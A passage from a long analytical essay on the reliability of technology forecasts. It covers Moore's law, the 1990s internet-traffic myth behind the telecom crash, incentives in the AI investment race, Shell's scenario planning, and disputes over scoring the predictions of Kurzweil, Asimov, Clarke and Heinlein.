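In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a graph with five points suggesting that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. He forecast that this would continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 components in 1975. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, finds that the forecast was quite accurate, but that what people call Moore's law is several laws, each replacing the last. In 1975 Moore changed the doubling time to two years, and in a popular later version it was eighteen months. Over a decade, doubling every year multiplies the number by 1,024, every eighteen months by about 100, and every two years by 32.

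The industry also changed which chips it counted. Microprocessors fell below the curve because they were less densely packed, so by the early 1980s people were applying the law to memory chips. Much of the law's reputation for accuracy comes from these revisions.

Companies used Moore's law to set production goals, and meeting those goals made the law look sound. In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Lécuyer (2020) argues that Moore designed it as a tool for selling chips and beating competitors. Intel, which Moore co-founded in 1968, could not keep pace with the law on its own because it depended on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment. Moore and his associates therefore promoted the law across the industry and set up national and then international roadmaps, which showed suppliers what chipmakers would need and when. Each supplier could invest in the next generation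 of machines because it expected the others to do the same. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* calls the result a self-fulfilling prophecy that companies kept going for fear of falling behind.

This is the most successful example of van Lente's mechanism, but nobody knows how much of the progress it caused. Morck notes that canals, railways, electrification and aviation also went through long periods of exponential improvement without anything like the chip industry's roadmap. Chips would probably have improved quickly anyway, and the law's main contribution may have been to keep hundreds of companies working to the same schedule.

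Belief also could not overcome every technical obstacle. In his 1975 revision, Moore assumed that a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, would soon leave chip designers little room for cleverer layouts. But natural background radiation caused errors in the devices, they failed commercially, and the slowdown he had expected by 1980 came almost immediately.

A transition narrative is much harder to fulfil in this way. A few dozen companies with a shared interest could agree on a schedule for improving chips and check each year whether they had kept to it. Nobody can set a schedule for families to break up or parliaments to give away power, so the success of Moore's law is weak evidence that people can bring about a new civilization by believing in it.

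### Traffic doubling every hundred days

In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce reported that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days", which is more than twelvefold growth each year. Its source was a software company's white paper, which used data only up to 1996 and relied partly on WorldCom, the owner of the largest internet backbone, UUNET. An industry association later traced the claim to a WorldCom press release of February 1997, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*.

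By October 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, of AT&T's research laboratory, had shown in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* that the claim was out of date. The backbone companies kept their figures secret, so the two had only public information. The public exchange points where networks met carried about 1,200 terabytes a month at the end of 1997. They estimated that this was about 30 per cent of all traffic, which gave a total of 4,000 terabytes. As a rough check, they multiplied 20 million home accounts by 25 hours a month at 5 kilobits per second, and got about 1,000 terabytes. Offices had more computers than homes, so the total had to be at least 2,000. On either estimate, the internet was far too small to have kept growing twelvefold a year. Traffic had grown about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996, but before and after that it had roughly doubled each year.

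Anyone could have done an even simpler check. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, started with the 15 terabytes a month that the backbone carried at the end of 1994 and applied another common version of the claim, that traffic doubled every three months. By the end of 2000, traffic would have been about 17 million times larger. That would have been 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, for each of 500 million users, most of whom had modems that could manage at most 28,000. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, put the real figure for December 2000 at 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the claim implied.

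Yet people kept repeating it. Late in 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fibre could not possibly meet demand. Companies spent about $30 billion on laying 90 million miles of fibre, according to NYU Stern, and most of it went unused. The builders Global Crossing, 360networks and Winstar went bankrupt. Odlyzko estimates in *What caused the telecom crash* that potential long-distance capacity in the United States grew about 500 times between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while demand grew about four times.

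The exact size of the glut is less certain. The widely repeated figure that networks were using only 3 per cent of their active capacity came from a Merrill Lynch study, and the bank later estimated 10.7 per cent for 2002. Fibre makers complained in Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* that such averages hide the busy hours, for which a network has to be built. Prices still point to a glut. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 conversations fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million in 2001.

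Odlyzko blames the crash mainly on the belief in runaway growth, but his own figures suggest that technical progress also contributed. Miles of fibre grew only fivefold, not far ahead of demand. Equipment that sent many colours of light down a single strand increased capacity another hundredfold. The builders were wrong about demand, but they would have had much less spare capacity if the engineers had been less successful. Investors were also pouring money into almost anything connected with the internet, so companies would have laid some fibre whatever anyone said about traffic.

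#### Why nobody corrected it

In 2010 Odlyzko asked network operators what they had thought of the claim at the time and reported their answers in *Summary on Internet traffic growth myths*. Newcomers and people at small companies had mostly taken it seriously, because their own traffic sometimes did explode. Veterans at large networks had known by the late 1990s that it was false but had not said so in public. Some felt loyal to colleagues in a small profession. Executives at Genuity, an independent backbone company, feared that if they admitted to slower growth, customers would think they were losing market share. Others found the claim useful when they wanted a bigger budget.

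AT&T's own internet division was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold each year, and its managers had not heard of the research their colleagues had published. When Odlyzko convinced them at the end of 2000 that the true figure was about twofold, many seemed disappointed. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold, so the division was gaining on its competitors, but it had lost a good argument for more resources. Odlyzko saw a parallel in how network engineers and managers asked for upgrades. They told executives that the network was 80 per cent full, without explaining that this figure described one important link at its busiest hour. He wrote of them, "Few people were lying, but many had incentives to maintain delusions".

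WorldCom's executives may not have been lying either. Odlyzko found that from 1997 to 2001 they were mostly talking about the capacity of UUNET alone, while journalists and the public heard a claim about traffic on the whole internet. From Shiller's account, we would expect a story to change as it spreads.

The episode fits Beckert's account less well. Investors acted on an imagined future, as he says they must, but better numbers were available. Coffman and Odlyzko wrote that there had always been plenty of evidence but no interest in looking at it. Some of the uncertainty that looks unavoidable in a boom persists because nobody has a reason to reduce it.

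One builder of undersea cables correctly expected traffic to double every year. According to Odlyzko in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, competitors who believed it would grow faster then built so many cables that the company failed.

### The AI build-out and the race

Investment in AI is far larger than investment in fibre was. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres for AI.

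Spending on this scale creates something like van Lente's requirements. A company that has signed a long lease on a data centre needs AI to be worth a great deal for years, and so do its landlords and power suppliers. Its executives would find it hard to announce that they had changed their minds. We can't infer from these commitments whether the demand will come. The fibre case suggests looking for measurements of demand by someone whose budget doesn't depend on the result.

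Belief may also shape the pace of AI development directly. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, observe that belief in transformative AI puts developers under pressure to get there first. Whether such a belief can create a race depends on what the developers want. Suppose two companies each value the outcomes at 4 if both hold back, 3 for racing alone, 2 if both race, and 0 for holding back while the other races. Each would rather hold back if the other did. But a company does better by racing if it thinks its rival is less than two-thirds likely to hold back. If someone convinces both companies that a race is inevitable, both will race, and each will then see the other's data centres as proof that the belief was right.

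If racing alone is worth 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, and talk of inevitability makes no difference. People who think the race is a self-fulfilling prophecy are assuming that developers would slow down if they trusted one another to do the same. People who think the prize for racing alone is too big for that can agree that everyone is racing but deny that the story is the cause. If they are right, only an outside penalty or an enforceable agreement would slow the companies down.

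### Interested people who are right

None of this makes a transition narrative false. Hudson recounts in *Seeing things that aren't there (yet)* that Glenn Seaborg promised nuclear-powered shuttles to the moon and plutonium-heated swimming pools for divers. Seaborg chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had an obvious interest in nuclear power. His predictions were wrong, but Moore had just as plain an interest in people buying more chips, and his forecast for 1975 was right. A forecaster's interest is a reason to check the numbers, but the forecast should be judged by the result of that check.

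Critics have interests too. Coffman and Odlyzko worked for AT&T, which competed with WorldCom, so a believer in the hundred-day claim could have dismissed them as spokesmen for an old telephone company, and would have lost money by doing so. Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, has accused some AI executives who warn of catastrophe of wanting regulation that shuts out new competitors. He may be right about some of them, but he also gains from fewer rules. Writers who predict that every boom will end in a crash have readers and speaking fees to protect, like the writers they criticise.

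Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in computer science, left Google in May 2023 over fears about AI. Giving up a job is good evidence that someone means what he says, but sincere people can be wrong, and a famous resignation also brings an audience. By contrast, the veterans of the backbone companies stayed quiet about internet traffic because they had something to lose by speaking up, and an outsider who took their silence for agreement would have been badly misled.

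### Forecasts that defeat themselves

The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948 with the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour and withdraw their money. He also noted the reverse, a prophecy that fails because of how people respond to it. Crowe's forecast of a fibre shortage was of this second kind, because investors who believed it paid for so much new capacity that the shortage never came.

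Warnings are often meant to work this way, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. In the late 1990s programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored only the last two digits of the year. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. That could mean the repairs worked or the danger was exaggerated. The best evidence comes from places that did less, such as Italy, which prepared late and also had few serious failures. This suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary, though Italian firms also ran software that other countries had already fixed.

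When a predicted harm doesn't happen, the forecaster can always say that people heeded the warning. This excuse is credible only if someone can identify what people did differently and explain how it prevented the harm. It doesn't apply to most of Toffler's forecasts, because hardly anybody was trying to stop the Third Wave.

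## Third explanation: the story is partly right, or useful without being right

The form of a story and the interests behind it would help a false story as much as a true one. People who defend long-range thinking offer the simpler explanation that these stories persuade because they contain a good deal of truth. Some also say that a story can prepare people for the future even if it never comes true. These claims need different evidence, and a writer who switches between them is hard to prove wrong.

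### Karnofsky's case for mediocre futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. A common reply was that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. The economist Tyler Cowen asked how good past thinkers had been at it, leaving aside those famous for getting big things right. Karnofsky answered in three steps in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022).

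At Karnofsky's request, a small firm called Arb Research collected predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their novels and not for their foresight. Asimov and Clarke got nearly half right and Heinlein about a third. Karnofsky would call the three "mediocre" but not "hopeless". He agreed that past futurists had often sounded far too confident, but he thought overconfident people could still have some foresight.

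He then argued that present forecasts of transformative AI rest on much more work than the novelists' predictions, which seemed to him mostly off-the-cuff guesses. AI forecasters had surveys of hundreds of researchers, reports that had taken thousands of hours, and training in stating probabilities. Given the stakes, he thought the AI forecasts had a high enough chance of being right for people to take the idea seriously, even if those forecasts were no better than Asimov's, or perhaps as bad as Heinlein's.

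The first step shows less than it seems to. Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark for a good hit rate, because what counts as good depends on how hard the predictions were. The predictions were also much narrower than a transition narrative. Asimov, for example, correctly predicted in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. Someone could get half of such predictions right and still be wrong every time they predicted the arrival of a new economic order.

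The second step has different problems. Karnofsky's own staff wrote the long reports, and extra knowledge had hardly improved the forecasts of the specialists Tetlock studied. Still, critics can check the work of a forecaster who publishes probabilities and reasons, which Asimov mostly did not do.

### Right about the machines

Luke Muehlhauser, who later studied forecasting at Open Philanthropy, had already suggested in *Futurism's Track Record* which parts of these stories tend to be right. He based his impressions on many old predictions and histories of invention. He thought respectable opinion almost always greatly underestimates what will become technically possible. Futurists do far better on that question as long as they respect known physics, but they often expect technologies too early. He found that they show little skill at predicting long-term social consequences or which inventions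 will sell.

A reader of his post offered airships as an example. People had the idea in the late seventeenth century, a prototype flew in the middle of the nineteenth, and factories were building them by the First World War. By then, many writers had predicted how airships would change war and travel. Nearly all were wrong, because the outcome depended on details such as wind drag and the strength of the frame.

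If Muehlhauser is right, a transition narrative tends to be most accurate on the claims that readers can check most easily. Someone who bought a home computer in 1990 could see that Toffler had been right about computers, and might then trust him on families and parliaments, where he had shown much less skill. The story would then owe part of its appeal to real foresight.

Muehlhauser called these impressions, not a survey, and they have two weaknesses. The first is that a claim that something is feasible has no deadline, so it can hardly ever be shown to be wrong. For technologies whose feasibility was still undecided, he looked at which way informed opinion was moving. Few thinkers in 1955 expected machines with general intelligence, and many more did by 1980. That example has held up well, but opinion can also move because a story is spreading, as it did among the investors who paid for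 unused fibre. The second weakness is selection. Murray Leinster described networked home computers in a 1946 short story, but another of Muehlhauser's readers pointed out that the pulp magazines printed so many stories that somebody could find a match for almost any invention.

He later became more cautious. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reported that he could learn little of value from past long-range forecasts, because many were too vague to score and it was hard to know how closely old forecasting exercises resembled present ones. This weakens Karnofsky's case, but also Cowen's challenge, since an unclear record does not show that futurists are hopeless.

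### The price of a false alarm

Karnofsky's argument from the stakes works like fire insurance, which households buy even though their houses will almost certainly not burn down. Suppose a government hears that a new technology will soon put many people out of work. Retraining schemes and a larger unemployment fund would cost $2 billion and, if the warning is right, prevent $20 billion of hardship. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance that the warning is right is above 2 ÷ 20, or 10 per cent. Acting on twenty such warnings would cost $40 billion. It would prevent $200 billion of hardship if half of them came true, but only $20 billion if one did.

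So a warning that is probably false can still deserve action. To show that the government should ignore the next such story, a sceptic has to show that its chance of being right is below the threshold for action, not just that most such stories fail.

But the threshold depends on the size of the disaster, and the storyteller supplies that figure. If somebody claims that the same $2 billion would prevent $2 trillion of hardship, spending it becomes worthwhile even if the story has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, though nobody has produced new evidence. A government that reasoned this way would have to pay for every sufficiently alarming story, and a hundred at $2 billion each would cost $200 billion. The calculation also leaves out the harm done by preparing for the wrong future and the people who stop listening after several false alarms.

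The government can limit the damage by requiring evidence for a claim's probability that does not depend on the claim's size. Larger claims usually need more things to go right, so their probability should usually be lower. The government can also weigh the costs and benefits of small steps separately. Suppose it would cost $50 million to measure how quickly firms are adopting the technology, and the early notice would leave the country $5 billion better off if the warning were true. The measurement would be worth funding if the warning had more than a 1 per cent chance of being true.

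Karnofsky was asking people to give the subject much more attention, which is closer to the $50 million than to the $2 billion. His argument is strong for that purpose but much weaker as support for an expensive policy, where it matters a great deal whether the chance is 2 per cent or 50.

### Shell and the oil shock

The claim that stories prepare people seems to avoid probabilities. Its usual example is the oil company Shell, which borrowed the scenario method from Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist. Fosbrook, in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, traces the method from projects on thermonuclear defence to company planning. Kahn set up the Hudson Institute after leaving the RAND Corporation in 1961 and sold his methods to large companies. In a Hudson exercise in 1967, Shell's planners considered one world of free trade and harmony and another of protectionism and government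 control. Kahn also made ordinary forecasts, and later judges found about 45 per cent of those in *The Year 2000* accurate.

Pierre Wack, who led the planning team at Shell, gives an inside account in *Scenarios* (1985). His team asked how much oil each exporting country would want to sell. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but could not usefully spend all the money they would bring in. Indonesia needed money but had far less oil. No country had both large reserves and a need for the money, so none had a reason to pump as much as the rich countries expected to burn.

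In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's directors two families of scenarios. In one, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when the exporters were due to renegotiate prices. The other set out what would have to happen for growth to continue as usual. One version required large discoveries in every region at once, exporters willing to pump oil for cash that inflation would erode, and no wars or accidents. The planners called it the "three-miracles" scenario. Breaking the managers' normal expectations into parts reversed the conjunction fallacy, because they could see how unlikely the combination was.

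The embargo came in October 1973. The business magazine *strategy+business* credits scenario planning with alerting Shell's directors in advance to that crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 fall in oil prices and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, remembers it differently. His *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) reports that the highest oil price in the January 1973 scenario book was $6.15 a barrel. He had privately guessed $10 to $12, which he says was about right. According to Jefferson, "the Rapids", the famous name for the coming turbulence, first appeared in a scenario book in October 1974, a year after the shock, whereas Wack dates it to 1973. Jefferson also says that the scenario work led Shell to buy a half share in a nuclear reactor business in 1973, which it gave up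 as unprofitable in 1981, and that Wack overlooked the risks that led to the 1979 shock.

Jefferson has his own reputation to protect, since he says he foresaw the overthrow of the Shah of Iran when nearly all his colleagues did not. But Wack also claimed only limited influence before the embargo, estimating that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios. Fosbrook doubted that the scenarios had affected strategy at all. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, concluded from Wack's papers that they had, but also noted that other oil companies were warning governments of shortages. Shell's planners may have foreseen the crisis, but no better than their rivals did.

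Shell also used scenarios to influence people outside the company. In *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), the historian Jenny Andersson describes them as tools for persuading governments and the public that the world still needed multinational oil companies. On that reading, Shell's scenarios worked much like the promises that van Lente studied.

Shell's scenario method is famous largely because people believe it predicted the oil shock. Its defenders deny that this was prediction, and *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) describes scenarios as "not projections, predictions, or preferences". But Wack wrote of the disruption that "we knew it would happen". If he knew, he was forecasting, and he deserves credit for being right about the event, though he was two years off on the date and, by Jefferson's figure, much too low on the price.

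### Evidence that scenario planning helps

One company's experience in one crisis cannot show whether a method works. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, report that earlier researchers had counted 23 ways of constructing scenarios, few of which anyone had tested. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions*, searched for experiments on how scenarios affect managers' judgment and found three, all with students. Two had tested whether scenarios make people more confident, with opposite results. A field study had found that companies using scenarios grew faster and made more profit, but successful companies may have more time and money for planning.

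Phadnis and colleagues then ran three experiments with professionals who had to judge long-range investments. On average, considering several scenarios did not change their confidence, which is disappointing for anyone who recommends scenarios as a cure for overconfidence. In *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility*, Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues (2019) questioned people at four companies before and after about four months of scenario work, and found no significant change in how agile they thought their organisation was.

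The most encouraging result comes from a laboratory study, *Overcoming strategic persistence*, in which players of a business simulation had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Those who had analysed several scenarios were better at changing course, though the effect depended on how well they had been doing before. This is close to what Wack wanted scenarios to do for managers, although playing a game is much simpler than running an oil company.

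Supporters can also cite a case from NASA's Johnson Space Center, summarised in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). In 2006 the centre's leaders rejected scenarios that took commercial human spaceflight seriously, because many of them thought it unrealistic. The centre later formed partnerships with companies and came to see itself as an "integrator" of other people's work. However, one of the two researchers who studied the case had spent more than thirty years at NASA, and nobody can say what the centre would have done without the scenario exercise. The same article reports that many of 24 large Australian companies that published climate scenarios treated them as a formality, and only some showed concrete changes in investment or strategy.

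The evidence suggests that comparing several futures can sometimes help people drop a failing plan. It gives little support to transition narratives, because Toffler and Schwab each offered only one future. A reader who prepared only for the Third Wave would have gone against Wack's advice to consider several.

### Telling a scenario from a retreat

An author whose forecast has failed can always say that it was only a scenario, so readers should check what the author wrote before anyone knew the outcome. An honest scenario describes at least one alternative future that the author takes seriously and that would call for different action. It also gives signs that would help readers tell which future was arriving. If either is missing, readers should treat the text as a forecast and score its accuracy.

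By this rule Toffler wrote a forecast. He allowed that the transition could be peaceful or bloody, but it led to the Third Wave either way, and his general warning in the introduction that nobody can know the future doesn't describe an alternative. Shell's 1973 scenarios, as Wack describes them, were also a forecast, in their case of a disruption. The planners included two versions in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, but they considered these illusions and used them to estimate how much Shell would regret preparing too early. That was a sensible way to assess the consequences of a false alarm, and most forecasters don't do as much.

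The rule applies to sceptics too. Someone who wrote in 1995 that the internet would change little cannot later say they were only exploring a possibility.

Readers can still criticize a scenario that passes the test. They can score the details it assigns to particular dates, as forecasters have done with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development published in 2025. They can also ask whether a set of scenarios allowed for what happened. Shell's planners presented several scenarios in January 1973, and within a year the price of oil was higher than in any of them.

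## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

People who check old predictions can reach very different totals for the same forecaster. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argues that technology improves at an accelerating rate, said in 2010 that 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were entirely or essentially correct. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions in 2022, gave him 4 out of 59. They disagreed more about how to read the predictions than about what had happened, so a hit rate means little unless the reader knows how the predictions were graded.

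### Innovations that were "very likely" by 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the century ended. Albright had a panel of technologists and futurists rate the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). The panel judged about 45 of the hundred to be good forecasts that came true in time.

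The words "very likely" allow a rough test of calibration. Muehlhauser took them to mean a 90 to 95 per cent chance. On that reading, at least 90 of the innovations should have arrived, but only about half that many did.

The results varied greatly by field. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, far above the average for the whole list. Albright thought this trend had lasted because falling computing costs let more people experiment, and their inventions lowered costs again. The economist John Kay had noticed the same pattern in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He wrote that someone in 1966 who projected past progress in materials, transport, medicines and everyday life would have expected far more change than came, and would have underestimated only electronics. This is encouraging for people who forecast computing, but it counts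 against writers such as Toffler and Schwab, who used the speed of computing to predict the speed of everything else.

In 2013 Shannon Fye, Carie Mullins and two colleagues tested whether nine features of published technology forecasts affected their accuracy, and found that only the method and how far ahead the predicted event was did. Forecasters who extrapolated from data did better than those who relied on judgment, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when. The forecasters were as likely to expect a technology too late as too early.

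Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, set out to check at least 400 more forecasts for Open Philanthropy. Even the precise ones took judgment to score. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached about 370, so the forecast was only 3 per cent too high. But the concentration was already about 327 in 1972, so the predicted rise of 53 was about a quarter larger than the actual rise of about 43. A 1977 forecast put the average for American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon. New cars achieved that in government tests, but the cars on the road averaged about 22.

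### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019 and later decades in unusual detail. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong divided the account of 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Nine volunteers gave ratings that were 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were 30 and 57 per cent. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance for such specific claims, and that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own mistakes.

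In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. His 34 volunteers rated 24 per cent of them true or weakly true and about half flatly false. They gave the highest rating to the prediction that the human underclass would continue to be an issue. They unanimously rated five predictions false, all of them about virtual reality or three-dimensional calls.

Luu's figure of 7 per cent has several causes. Armstrong used a single book, whereas Luu used Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, which an ally of Kurzweil had cited as proof that 86 per cent of them were right. Luu also judged each prediction as written, counted near misses as wrong, and marked a prediction joined by "and" as right only if every part was right. For example, Kurzweil expected people in 2009 to use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because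 only the book-sized computers had arrived.

Dividing a prediction into parts can instead raise the forecaster's score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers noticed that this had been split into two statements, the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore scored one out of two for a passage that Luu's rule would score as zero out of one, and the correct half was hardly a prediction.

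Luu also objected to how Armstrong calculated the share of "true" ratings for 2019, which was 12 per cent. Armstrong had pooled every rating by every volunteer. When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction instead, only 3 of the 105 predictions (3 per cent) came out as true. But averaging pulls scores towards the middle when volunteers disagree. If seven call a prediction true and three call it weakly false, the average is 1.9 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), so the prediction counts as only weakly true. Averaging also reduces the number of outright failures. By Luu's method 32 of the 105 predictions (30 per cent) were false, whereas about half of the pooled ratings were. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did badly under either method, but the 3 per cent figure is partly a result of averaging.

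Luu's complaint that volunteers skipped many statements applies more to the predictions about 2009, which had only about three ratings each. For 2019, most of the volunteers rated all 105 predictions.

### One prediction, several scores

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would be using computer displays built into eyeglasses. He later defended the prediction as correct, saying it "did not say that all displays would be this way", according to the journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. Some such glasses existed in 2009, so he was right on that reading.

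Luu judged Kurzweil's prediction about display glasses to be wrong. Pilots already wore head-mounted displays in 1999, so if use by a few specialists counted, the prediction was already true when he made it. The prediction is meaningful only if it refers to ordinary people, and they were not wearing the glasses in 2009.

A grader who allows partial credit could award 0.5 because the technology existed but had not spread. A grader who ignores deadlines could call the prediction correct but early, since by 2025 companies were selling glasses with small built-in displays to the public. Graders who agree on all the facts can therefore give the same prediction full marks, half marks or nothing. Most of the ambiguity comes from Kurzweil's word "used", which doesn't specify how many people.

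When judging a forecast, its difficulty matters as much as its wording. Admirers often credit Kurzweil with foreseeing, in 1990, that people would use portable computers to reach distant libraries and databases. Rennie replied that anyone in France could already have seen this coming. France's government had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals since 1981, and by 1987 almost three million were in use for tasks such as looking up phone numbers and talking to strangers. Kurzweil was right, but anyone who expected other countries to copy France could have made a similar forecast.

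### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Arb Research ran into the same problems in its study for Karnofsky. Its staff collected 475 files, about a third of the non-fiction by the three novelists, and had contractors score the predictions in them. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) described the results as not great but not terrible.

Karnofsky calculated his hit rates by leaving out predictions that the scorers called ambiguous or near misses. Luu objected that near misses should count as misses. The table gives hit rates from the same scores for predictions reaching at least thirty years ahead, with all of these doubtful cases left out, counted as wrong or counted as right.

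| | Right | Wrong | Doubtful | Doubtful left out | Doubtful wrong | Doubtful right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Asimov's score can therefore change by 21 points even if every judgment about his individual predictions stays the same. Luu would also remove many of the answers marked "right". One was a passage in which Asimov mostly asked questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting, and Luu could not find a prediction in it.

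Arb's scorers also had to decide how much of the surrounding text to consider. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite eight years later, and one of Karnofsky's readers thought the prediction should be marked right. Arb's data collector kept it as wrong because it came from a passage about an elderly aunt retiring to the Moon, so Heinlein must have meant travel for ordinary people. The same reader pointed out that Arb had marked Heinlein right for predicting that a single electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent, and Arb changed that score to ambiguous.

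The study deserves more trust than most because Arb published every score and invited people to challenge them, which made these disputes possible. Kurzweil, by contrast, announced his score of 102 out of 108 before releasing the analysis behind it.

### Scoring with language models

Arb's work took about eight person-weeks, which is too much work to repeat for every author with a theory of the future. Jonny Spicer of the forecasting organisation Sage tried to automate it in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*. Spicer gave a newspaper article by Asimov to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, and asked them to extract the predictions about technology. GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions across runs, and o1 was more consistent, finding between 12 and 17.

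In a typical run, the model found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb's readers had found, and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as the readers did. Two of the four it missed were about birth rates, and Spicer thought the model had excluded them because they weren't about technology. It had probably merged the other two, about a space station and a return to the Moon, with similar predictions.

Ten is a small sample, and the seven agreements are less independent than they look because Spicer had adjusted his instructions several times to bring the model's harsher scores closer to Arb's. A model tuned this way learns to copy Arb's choices, including those Luu rejects. It could still greatly reduce the work, and newer models would probably extract the predictions more reliably, but somebody would still have to decide whether a near miss counts as a miss. A more useful experiment might have a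 model score every prediction under several rules and report the full range of scores.

### Whether, when and with what effect

These studies mix three kinds of prediction: what will be technically possible, when it will arrive, and how it will change people's lives. Muehlhauser's impression was that futurists predict technical possibility well but dates and social consequences poorly. Arb's scorers separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about its effects on the economy or culture, which allows a rough test of that impression.

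Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were all more accurate about what technology could do than about its effects on the economy and culture. Asimov was right on 11 of 15 technical predictions (73 per cent) and 12 of 37 social ones (32 per cent). Clarke was right on 85 of 167 technical predictions (51 per cent) and 44 of 110 social ones (40 per cent), and Heinlein on 14 of 34 (41 per cent) and 5 of 26 (19 per cent). Asimov made too few technical predictions for his 73 per cent to be very reliable.

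Arb could say much less about dates, because most of the predictions had none. For undated predictions, its staff used the average time span of the same author's dated ones. Kurzweil gave dates, and some readers have suggested that his predictions for 2009 had largely come true by 2019. If he is always about ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should hold by 2029. If change takes twice as long as he expects, they should hold by 2039. Both ideas can be checked, but most of his predictions would stay true once they came true, so his score should rise with time under almost any theory.

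In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year. Luu found that the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poor countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil expected to reach the one-year threshold in 2029, which was 13 years away, compared with at most ten when he made the first forecast.

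Forecasters can also underestimate a technology. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, Andrew Odlyzko agrees that most technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but notes that mobile phones surprised even some of their promoters, and that people had underestimated computers before that.

Predictions about social effects can fail even when the forecaster is right about the technology. In 1998 the futurist Patrick Dixon saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. Kay gave the example of the automated grocery shop, which was technically feasible by 1998 but nobody seemed to want.

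Toffler had trouble with trends as well as effects. Luu found most of *Future Shock* (1970) too vague to score, but thought Toffler tended to pick trends that were about to stop. One was the speed of travel, which Toffler used to show that change was accelerating. People had reached 100 miles an hour in the 1880s, 400 in 1938 and 800 by 1958, and astronauts were orbiting at 18,000. Most airline passengers still travel at well under 800 miles an hour. He also expected people to colonise the ocean floor long before 2000 and to begin controlling the weather in the 1970s.

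### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

The economist John Maynard Keynes made an unusually clear economic and social forecast in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He argued that the slump of the time hid a much longer period of growth. He predicted that the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, provided that there were no major wars and no major increase in population.

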